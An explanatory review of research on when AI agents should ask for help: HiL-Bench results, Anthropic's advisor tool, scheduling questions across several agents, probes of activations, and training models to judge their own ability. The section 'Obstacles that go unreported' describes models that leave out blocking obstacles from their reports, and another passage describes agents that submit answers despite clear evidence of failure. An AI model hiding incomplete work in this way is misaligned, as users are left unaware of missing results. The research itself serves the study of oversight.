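Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, and each of those four resolves one gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%. An agent that asked one good question and guessed the rest would score 33%.

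The researchers ran each model once with all the missing information supplied and once with only the ask_human tool. The table's pass rates are the share of tasks the model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Tasks | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
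| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

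The models had the skill to do most of these tasks, but they failed to ask for what they needed. The pass rates exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to Claude's result on the SQL tasks.

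Newer models did better, though unevenly. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the gaps in the software tasks, about twice as many as GPT-5.4, and passed 32% of those tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 9% to 15% on software but stayed at 39% on SQL.

Every task in the benchmark is missing information, so the agent should always ask about something. The results therefore don't show how often these agents would interrupt someone about a fully specified task. They also don't show how well the agents judge difficulty, since a model that recognizes a missing requirement may still misjudge how hard a task is when nothing is missing.

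### Most gaps appear only during the work

To check when the gaps become visible, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the SQL tasks and the ask_human tool, but no access to the databases or business documents. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the task description itself.

An agent that must decide before it starts whether to escalate would therefore miss most of these gaps, however good its judgment, and so would an outside classifier that reads only the request. An agent that can decide during the work has a better chance of catching them, but only if it stops to ask before it has built too much on a wrong assumption.

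### Different ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts and found different patterns in the three model families.

The GPT models mostly formed a wrong belief early and acted on it. They asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although the average task had almost four gaps. In one case, according to the documentation, a database had no column called "economic_resilience". GPT-5.4 still decided that the column must contain what the user meant by stable economic conditions, and used it in a query. Adding the ask_human tool hardly changed this pattern, since a model has no reason to ask about a gap it doesn't notice.

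Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per SQL task, but many were too broad or poorly targeted. On software tasks, it averaged only 2.7 questions and usually made assumptions instead.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored for much longer than the other models and often failed to take the decisive step. It was also the only model that wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible, but even then it sometimes submitted an answer. Trinh and colleagues conclude that detecting uncertainty and resolving it are separate skills.

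The evidence that this last pattern is specific to Claude is thin. It comes from SQL attempts in which a model pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When the models couldn't ask for help, Claude submitted despite clear evidence of failure in 9 of 20 such attempts (45%), a much higher share than the other models. When they could ask, Claude did so in 8 of 20 (40%) and GPT-5.3-Codex in 12 of 34 (35%), so the difference nearly disappeared.

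### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behavior, to train the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. A model that found four of five gaps with six questions would therefore earn 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.8 points, while one that asked 50 questions to find the same four would score −2.6.

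These numbers imply a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, each new gap found adds 0.25 points to the final reward, which brings the total for a successful question to 0.55 points. A useless question loses 0.1 points, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance of hitting a gap is above about 15%. An operator whose engineers have little time might want a much higher threshold.

Separate versions of the model were trained on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks, and each was tested on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Recall, precision and pass rates all rose, although the reward did not count whether the model completed the task. Each version also got better at asking for help on the other kind of task, but by less.

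This suggests that the model learned something more general than which details database questions tend to omit. But each test has only 30 tasks, and both kinds of task use the same simulated human and method of hiding gaps. Other training methods aim to improve the model's estimate of whether it will succeed, which this reward does not measure.

### A stronger model on call

With Anthropic's advisor tool, described earlier, an agent can escalate to a stronger model instead of an engineer. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the smaller model, called the executor, makes a call that contains no text, and Anthropic's servers send the stronger model the whole conversation so far, including tool results. The stronger model has no tools, and its advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long.

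This design removes one of the problems in HiL-Bench because the executor can't ask a badly worded question, but the executor still has to choose the right moment to ask for help.

Anthropic published results for the advisor tool in April 2026. With Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, a coding benchmark, than it did alone, and cost 11.9% less per task. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 19.7% to 41.2% on BrowseComp, the web search benchmark, when it used the advisor. Haiku with the advisor cost more than Haiku alone but 85% less than Sonnet alone, which scored higher.

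The advisor was not the only difference between the two Sonnet setups. Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, and it received a special coding prompt only when it had the advisor. These differences may account for some of the saving, and could have raised or lowered the score.

Even a clean comparison would not show that the executor called for help on its hardest decisions, because advice from a stronger model could help at almost any point in a task. To test the executor's judgment, Anthropic would have to compare the executor's calls with the same number of calls made at random or fixed points.

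Anthropic's tests of a reminder give some idea of how well executors judge when to call the advisor. If an executor had not called the advisor in its first turn, it received a short message pointing this out and suggesting a call if the task involved a non-obvious design decision. This raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, so Haiku had been missing useful opportunities to ask. The reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate.

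The timing mattered too. After a reminder, Haiku called the advisor immediately in 98% of attempts and Sonnet in 74%, whether or not they had read enough of the task to get useful advice. On tasks where the executor would normally have first called the advisor at the seventh turn or later, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic warns that an early call can replace a later, better-informed one.

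Much of Anthropic's advice ties advisor calls to stages of the work. Under its suggested coding prompt, the executor should consult the advisor after looking around but before writing anything, and again before declaring the task done. A stricter version for Haiku requires a call before the first change to any file, even a one-line edit, and describes this as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". A close variant of that prompt raised Haiku's pass rate on coding tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a web research benchmark by about 4 points.

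With Opus as the executor, a similar rule added 7 to 10 points on tasks where Opus had been calling too rarely. It also caused unnecessary calls on tasks that needed no planning, and the net effect on a mixed set of tasks was close to zero. At least on coding, the weaker executor gained more from a rule that overrode its judgment, while Opus usually called at an appropriate rate without one.

### Obstacles that go unreported

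An agent that fails to ask for help can still report what went wrong when it finishes. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, its two new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

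When an agent doesn't mention that part of a task is incomplete, it removes the last opportunity to escalate. If it says that it could not find last month's sales file, the user can supply the file and run the task again. But if it produces a report without the file and doesn't say so, the user may not realize that anything is missing. The omission may be harder to notice with a more capable model, since its work will look more complete.

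The models may have noticed the obstacle even when they didn't report it. OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. As with the AbstentionBench prompt, at least some of the problem is what models report by default. An agent's list of everything that blocked it is also easier to verify than a percentage, because a user can check whether the file was there.

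### When several agents share one person

A person who supervises several agents can answer only one question at a time, so an unnecessary question delays the others. Benchmarks with a simulated human mostly ignore this delay. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites two examples of organizations that already have to manage it. If it is short of staff, the restaurant booking company OpenTable can adjust when its customer service agents escalate, and some Anthropic employees have built tools to sort the competing requests from their agents.

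Waiting makes escalating more expensive, which lowers the threshold. In the earlier login example, an engineer's time cost $50 and a bad repair cost $200, so the threshold was 75%. If the question also holds up another agent's work at a cost of $20, escalating costs $70 and the threshold falls to 65%, but an agent that sees only its own task can't know about the extra $20.

Wang and colleagues study agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search existing records for it, ask the person, or do other work that doesn't depend on it. The person is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all carry a penalty.

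Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with a probability of 30%. After one failure, the probability falls to 21%, and after two, to 14%. An agent that has already sent its question should keep searching while it waits, as long as:

chance of finding it × (cost of an answer + expected cost of waiting) > cost of a search

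If the penalty is 1 for an answer, 2 for the expected wait and 0.1 for a search, the agent should stop after five failures. Before it has asked, it must also consider the penalty for interrupting the person. It should ask at once if that penalty is 1.5 or less, but search up to three times first if it is 8.

It can be right for an agent to ask for help sooner when it has other work to do. It can continue that work while it waits for a reply, whereas searching for the answer itself would interrupt it. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search first, because it would otherwise sit idle. In one example, adding one unit of other work raised the probability that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, and this was still the best policy. Letting agents withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves can have a similar effect. An agent that asks few questions is therefore not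 necessarily using people's time well.

A person helping several agents should sometimes answer a less urgent question first. Suppose agent A has urgent work and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, while agent B has less urgent work and a 10% chance. With only these two, the person should answer A first. If there is also an agent C, whose answer isn't in the records, the person should answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free to help C. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated for each task separately can get every such case right.

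One proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average loss was only 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. Its loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most important task without searching. Compared with a policy that optimized each task separately, its loss was only 1.1% lower on average, but 12.1% lower in simulations with 48 tasks.

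The researchers also tested the policy with real language model agents, which chose suppliers for a purchasing manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with optimizing each task separately. However, there were only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely among them. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

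These savings depend on the agents knowing what information they lack. In the model, every agent knows which piece is missing and roughly how likely it is to find it, and never proceeds on a guess. The agents in HiL-Bench often failed to recognize what was missing, and ordering questions better doesn't help if an agent never asks the one it needs to.

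## What the model's internal states show about its chances

A model's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes text, may contain information about whether it is likely to fail at a task, even when its output shows no sign of difficulty. Training affects how confident a model's writing sounds, including its stated estimates of its chances. If activations predict failure better than stated estimates do, an operator with access to the activations could use them to decide when to escalate.

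### What stated confidence leaves out

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compares several estimates of whether a model will manage to produce a particular word. Before the attempt, a probe and the probability the model gave to the token "Yes" when asked whether it knew the word both reliably beat chance, but the model's written confidence rating did not.

Probes also did better than stated confidence in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a study of two reasoning models. On one set of short factual questions, a Qwen model's stated confidence was off by 66 percentage points on average. The probe was better calibrated and better at ranking answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a smaller gap for an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. Forecasts made with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those made with 75% confidence were right 44% of the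 time. A probe cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a model's activations clearly indicated whether a computation was working from corrupted input. The model's stated confidence, however, mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

An operator can sometimes estimate a model's chances nearly as well from its outputs as from its internal states. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe had a Brier score of 0.184 after recalibration, while four confidence measures based on outputs scored between 0.187 and 0.198.

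### How to build a probe

Lugoloobi and colleagues built probes for several open-weight models in the following way:

1. Give the model a problem and stop it before it writes its first token. By then it has read the whole problem.
2. Record the activations at one layer and at one of the last few token positions. This gives a long list of numbers, h.
3. Let the model attempt the problem repeatedly, and label the problem with the result. The label can be the share of correct attempts, or a yes or no for whether the most common of five answers was right.
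4. Fit a linear classifier to the yes-or-no labels. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the products to get a score s, and converts the score to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−s).
5. Try different layers and positions, keep the combination that works best on a set of validation problems, and test it once on new problems.

To predict the share of correct attempts instead, the researchers fitted an ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

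Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation, since the model has to process the problem anyway. But the probe is a separate program trained on the model's past results, so its success does not show that the model itself uses the information.

### Human difficulty and the model's own

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared two measures of difficulty on about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a score based on secondary school students' results and the model's own success rate. They used Spearman correlation to measure how well the probes ranked the problems, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means an unrelated one.

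The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. A classifier that used only the words in the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate. Much of what makes a problem hard for students is therefore visible in its wording. The model's chances of success are harder to predict, whether from the wording or from its internal states.

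Part of the difference may come from noisy labels, since OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made too few attempts at each problem to measure its success rate precisely. But the correlation was still only 0.64 for the smaller Qwen models, which made ten times as many attempts.

At every level of reasoning effort, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. This makes the probe more useful for deciding when to escalate, even though its signal is weaker.

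The probes' advantage over the word-based classifier was larger on mathematics than on coding. On mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.84 for single answers, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. On coding problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the classifier.

### Why longer reasoning makes failures harder to predict

GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. As the setting rose from low to high, the average AUROC of its probes on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This average combines three test sets of very different sizes and excludes the AMC problems.

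| Test set | Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| **Average of these three** | | **0.78** | **0.70** | **0.64** |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Most of the fall comes from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. At high effort, the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC of 0.38 depends on how the probe ranked just two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The ten-point fall on AMC is better evidence of a real decline, since AMC has nearly 3,000 problems. There was no decline on MATH.

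A decline makes sense for reasoning models because the probe uses activations from before the reasoning starts, so it can't detect mistakes the model makes or corrects thousands of tokens later. The failures that remain at high effort may also depend less on the question. On AMC, the word-based classifier's AUROC fell too, from 0.69 to 0.63, so the decline isn't only due to the activations becoming harder to read.

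The researchers also tried a non-linear probe, a small neural network that can detect combinations of activations that a weighted sum misses. At high effort, its average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. They concluded that the information was still present but less accessible. But the whole improvement comes from the two failed AIME problems. The non-linear probe did worse than the linear one on MATH (0.82) and GSM8K (0.61). It also did worse at predicting success rates on AMC, with a correlation of only 0.11 at high effort. These results give little reason to think a more complex probe would solve the problem.

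Operators of reasoning models should therefore refit the probe for each effort setting, and may need to read the activations again during the reasoning. The probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* can be used during reasoning because it gives an estimate at any point before the model commits to an answer.

### How much a probe saves

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five options for each problem: two models with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at each effort setting. Every option had its own probe. The system picked the one with the highest value of

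predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of always using high effort while costing about 70% less.

An operator could have made most of that saving without a probe. Always using medium effort would have cost 71% less than high effort and solved 91.4% of the problems. When the researchers included the cost of reading each problem with every model, the probes reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, compared with $11.78 for medium effort, a gain of 0.7 points for about 7% more money. On GSM8K, where one of the cheap models did as well as any, the probes saved nothing compared with always using that model.

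In a simpler test that more closely resembles escalation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered a problem if its probe estimated at least a 60% chance of success. Otherwise, the problem went to GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort. This setup matched GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on MATH at 17% lower cost.

A perfect choice among the five options would have solved 95.7% of the problems for $6.37, so better predictions could save much more.

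### Probes on unfamiliar questions

These results come from probes trained on problems similar to the test problems, and such probes can fail on a new kind of task. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a probe trained on the school-level word problems in GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.54 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH itself. The researchers did not test whether probes trained on mathematics also work on code.

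Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more broadly in *No Answer Needed*. They averaged a model's activations separately over trivia questions it answered correctly and those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction. About 2,560 questions were enough to match the results from the full set of more than 48,000.

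They compared this probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier trained on the text of the same trivia questions. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
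| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe generalized well to other factual questions, but the text classifier lost most of its accuracy on them. For the other five models, the text classifier outperformed the probe on trivia but usually did worse on everything else. This suggests the classifier had learned features specific to trivia questions.

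The probe trained on trivia failed on GSM8K for all six models, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. Activations do contain some information about success on those problems, since probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K reached 0.63 to 0.77, though with a partly different set of models. But the direction in activation space that a probe learns from trivia is the wrong one for detecting that information.

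Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt urged them to answer. These questions had lower scores than the ones the models attempted and got wrong. The direction therefore seems related to a model's decision to abstain, although the experiment did not show that it causes the decision.

### Training the model's own reading of a question

An ordinary probe uses activations that the model computes to write the next token. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a special token after the question and trains the model to process it in a way that helps predict success. This training adds weights that apply only to the special token, and the model discards the token before answering, so its answers stay the same.

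With Qwen3-8B, IntroLM had an AUROC of 0.89 on a mixture of academic questions and school mathematics, and 0.86 on HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from long reference passages. DeBERTa, a separate text classifier, scored 0.76 and 0.72. A simple classifier on Qwen's existing activations reached 0.87 and 0.81, so most of IntroLM's gain over DeBERTa came from using Qwen's activations. Part of the gap on HotpotQA also came from input length, since DeBERTa read only the first 512 tokens and IntroLM fell to 0.78 under the same limit.

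In a simulated handover from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, IntroLM needed on average 30% fewer calls to the larger model than DeBERTa at the same reliability on the mixed questions, and 41% fewer on HotpotQA. The calculation counts every answer from the larger model as correct, so it ignores questions that both models would get wrong. The training and test questions came from the same datasets, and the researchers did not test code or multi-turn conversations.

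Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, use a method that needs no training. They ask the model whether it can answer a question and, without letting it reply, calculate the probability of "Yes" from the activations at every layer and at the last few tokens. The model's "Internal Confidence" is a weighted average of these probabilities, with the most weight on the last layer and token.

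The method's AUROC over trivia, science and GSM8K averaged 0.60 for the smallest of three models and 0.67 for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. This signal is weak but quick to compute, taking 0.3 seconds per question on GSM8K, where its AUROC was 0.67. Methods that had the model answer first took 10 to 181 seconds and scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The method needs no labeled examples from a new domain, but its calibration varied widely. For Qwen2.5-14B, the calibration error was 6 points on GSM8K and 27 on trivia, so an operator would still need past results to set a sensible threshold.

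### Games that avoid self-report

Probes show what information an outside program can extract from a model, but not whether the model can act on that information. Asking the model is a poor test, because its reply may imitate how people talk about their confidence. Christopher Ackerman therefore adapted a method from animal research, in which an animal can skip a trial when it is unsure.

Before the Delegate Game begins, a test establishes which questions the model can answer alone. In the game, the model first sees which of 50 questions its teammate got right, then tries to get the highest score for the team by answering or delegating. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reports results for 17 models on science and factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

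A model could do well just by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore removed the effect of visible cues, including the question's topic, its length and how hard people had rated it. For some models, he also removed the effect of the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He measured the remaining link between a model's earlier result and its decision as a partial correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many models had values significantly above zero, but the highest was 0.3.

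The models' uncertainty in the earlier test predicted their decisions in the game better than the correctness of their answers did. For models that supply token probabilities, the partial correlation between the entropy of their multiple-choice answers and their decisions reached nearly 0.5. Compared with these decisions, the models' stated confidence usually tracked entropy less closely and the visible cues more closely. This suggests that a model's decisions can reflect information missing from its stated confidence.

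Few models used the information well. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better team member would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Others relied on misleading cues. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. In the earlier experiments in *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept delegating questions whose answer was a person, although its accuracy on them was about average.

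### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is generally hard

A model may succeed in these experiments because it has access to something specific to itself, such as whether it has retrieved a fact, or because it has learned from its training data which questions people and models tend to get wrong. *Metacognition in LLMs* describes a sceptical view similar to the second explanation, in which apparent metacognition is a by-product of imitating patterns in that data.

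A model that recognises only what is generally hard will tend to escalate questions that the helper also fails, which is the problem Bouchard found in cascades. An outside classifier could also learn the same cues without using the model.

One test of whether a model has special knowledge of its own chances is whether another model can predict its results equally well. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. This is only weak evidence against self-knowledge, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model.

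IntroLM makes a similar comparison using AUROC, a measure on which always predicting success scores 0.5. A version built on Qwen3-8B predicted the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's results with an AUROC of 0.838, while the smaller model predicted its own with 0.842. Moran and Whiting's comparisons of models' stated judgements also favored the explanation that difficulty is shared across models.

But all these tests include many questions on which both models succeed or both fail, and a good sense of general difficulty is enough to predict those results. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) therefore also tested probes only on questions that one model got right and the other wrong. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained one probe on its own activations and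 others on the activations of different models on the same questions.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than other models' activations did. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations predicted factual success better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small. With a larger model added to the comparison, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage, and on one dataset other models' activations usually worked better.

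This test puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage. If they indicate whether that model will succeed, they give the wrong prediction for the model being tested whenever only one of the two is right. But that could happen only if activations carry information about a model's own success, so the result would still be evidence against the idea that they reflect only difficulty shared by both models.

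The contrast between facts and mathematics is plausible. Whether a model can name a footballer's birthplace depends on what its training data included, whereas the difficulty of an equation depends largely on its structure, which any capable model can detect. The advantage on factual questions also appeared only after roughly the first quarter of the layers, which is consistent with memory retrieval. Ashuach and colleagues did not test coding, which requires both reasoning and knowledge of particular libraries.

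Ackerman's games address the cue explanation in other ways. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers or delegates with its next token, so it could pick a highly probable answer without assessing its confidence at all. When Ackerman had models decide whether to delegate first and answer only later, the link between their decisions and their earlier uncertainty became weaker but generally remained.

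In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question again, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and has to give a different one without seeing what it said before. Knowing which questions are hard doesn't help with this task. Many models changed their answers more often than they did when told that their earlier answer had been lost, but the increase was at most about half of what was possible. For some models, random variation could explain the increase. Three OpenAI models passed all the checks against such explanations on both sets of questions.

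*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times. It compares attempts at the same question, which rules out the question's general difficulty as an explanation for differences between them. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to a prediction that already accounted for the question's difficulty, but they could still help distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. An operator could use such a signal to help decide whether to let an attempt continue, even if it adds little to the choice of which questions to escalate at the start.

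## Training models to recognise what they can solve

If a model's activations contain information about its chances of solving a task that its stated estimates leave out, training might teach the model to use that information when it decides whether to escalate. But the same weights also solve the tasks, so training can change the ability that the model is learning to judge. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 practice problems, and an operator trains it to keep those 70 and escalate the other 30. If the training damages its problem-solving so that it can now solve only 40, the model may match every label and still keep at least 30 problems that it will fail, because the labels reflect what it could solve before training.

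### Labels from five attempts

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judged their ability to solve questions and how much the training damaged that ability. They trained four Qwen3 models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) and two OLMo2 models (7 and 13 billion) to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a question or delegate it.

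To make the labels, the researchers had each model attempt every training question five times before it was trained. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one of the five answers was right. The science questions were multiple-choice, which makes lucky guesses more likely, so at least three answers had to be right. After training, each model attempted the test questions again, and the researchers scored its decisions against these new results, so it got no credit for keeping a question it could no longer solve.

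The study compared two kinds of training. In fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the label, either alone or after a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it did not.

Reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same question and strengthens the better ones, so a model learns nothing from a question when every reply earns the same reward. This was a problem at first because the untrained Qwen3 models chose to solve almost everything themselves. The researchers therefore started with questions on which the model's 16 replies included both decisions to solve and decisions to escalate. For Qwen3-4B, only 183 of the 2,260 mathematics questions qualified. Without this warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter model chose to solve 484 of 490 test questions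 itself.

### How well the models judged themselves

The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for decisions to solve and the F1 for decisions to delegate. F1 combines precision and recall, as in the Ask-F1 formula earlier. Because macro-F1 weights both decisions equally, a model can't score well by always making the more common choice. Suppose a model can solve 75 of 100 questions and decides to solve all 100. Its decisions to solve have a precision of 75% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Its F1 for delegating is zero, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43, although 75% of its decisions are right.

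The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. "Ability kept" is the model's accuracy after training as a percentage of its accuracy before.

| Training | Macro-F1, mathematics | Ability kept, mathematics | Macro-F1, science | Ability kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Labels only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Labels with the model's own explanations | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
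| Labels with a larger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

On mathematics, reinforcement learning gave the best score for all six models, between 0.75 and 0.89. Part of that score comes from recognising which benchmark a problem belongs to, but a shuffling test showed that this doesn't explain all of it. On science, the scores were only 0.57 to 0.69. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuning with explanations worked slightly better there than reinforcement learning.

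A method that needs no changes to the model also did better than the trained model on science. Qwen3-4B answered each question five times and delegated those on which its answers disagreed too much. Its macro-F1 was 0.75 on science and 0.78 on mathematics, where the trained model did slightly better. But this method requires five full answers before deciding whether to escalate, whereas the trained model decided after writing an average of 151 tokens per mathematics question and 185 per science question.

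### Keeping the ability to solve

Fine-tuning on labels alone left the six models with an average of 34% of their original ability in mathematics and 20% in science. The loss varied greatly between models. In mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept 89% of its ability, while OLMo2-7B kept 2%.

Yang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B through three passes over the science questions. With label-only fine-tuning, its decisions increasingly matched the original labels, but its accuracy collapsed after the first pass and its decisions matched its current ability less well. With reinforcement learning, its decisions increasingly matched both the original labels and its current ability.

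Reinforcement learning did not update the labels either, but they stayed accurate because the model's ability hardly changed. In eight tests on mathematics and coding, an average of 4.5% of questions switched between solvable and unsolvable after training. About 5.4% would have switched by chance if an unchanged model had repeated the five attempts.

Gentler fine-tuning can also protect a model's ability. One version left the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones. The two smallest Qwen3 models kept 99% to 100% of their ability with this method, but their macro-F1 on mathematics was 0.73 and 0.62, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same set of runs. A classifier that used the original models' activations, like the probes in the previous section, scored 0.70 and 0.71. Preserving ability therefore accounts for only part of reinforcement learning's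 advantage. The classifier would still be a reasonable choice for an operator who can't risk changing the working model.

### Its own ability or general difficulty

Yang and colleagues tested whether the training carries over to new kinds of task by giving the two smallest Qwen3 models 722 Python problems. Before training, the models delegated at most two of these problems, although they solved only 8% to 17% of the hardest ones. Training on decisions about mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's macro-F1 on code from 0.36 to 0.64. Training on decisions about science problems raised Qwen3-4B's from 0.41 to 0.63. Neither model became worse at coding.

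The models still kept too many problems. After science training, Qwen3-4B delegated 81 problems, of which it could solve only 18%. It kept the other 641 and failed about 170 of them, more than twice the number it delegated.

The researchers also used these problems to test whether the models had learned about their own abilities or only about what is difficult in general. For comparison, they used OLMoE, a small model from a different developer with different training data. They had OLMoE and the Qwen3 models each write 32 solutions to each problem, and used the share that passed the tests as each model's success rate.

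After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, each Qwen3 model's decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate. When the model's own success rate was controlled for instead, the correlation with OLMoE's success rate was only 0.04 to 0.09. The Qwen3 models' decisions also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher in macro-F1 than a rule that delegated the same number of problems but chose those OLMoE failed most often, even though the rule used 32 tested solutions per problem and the Qwen3 models saw only the problem.

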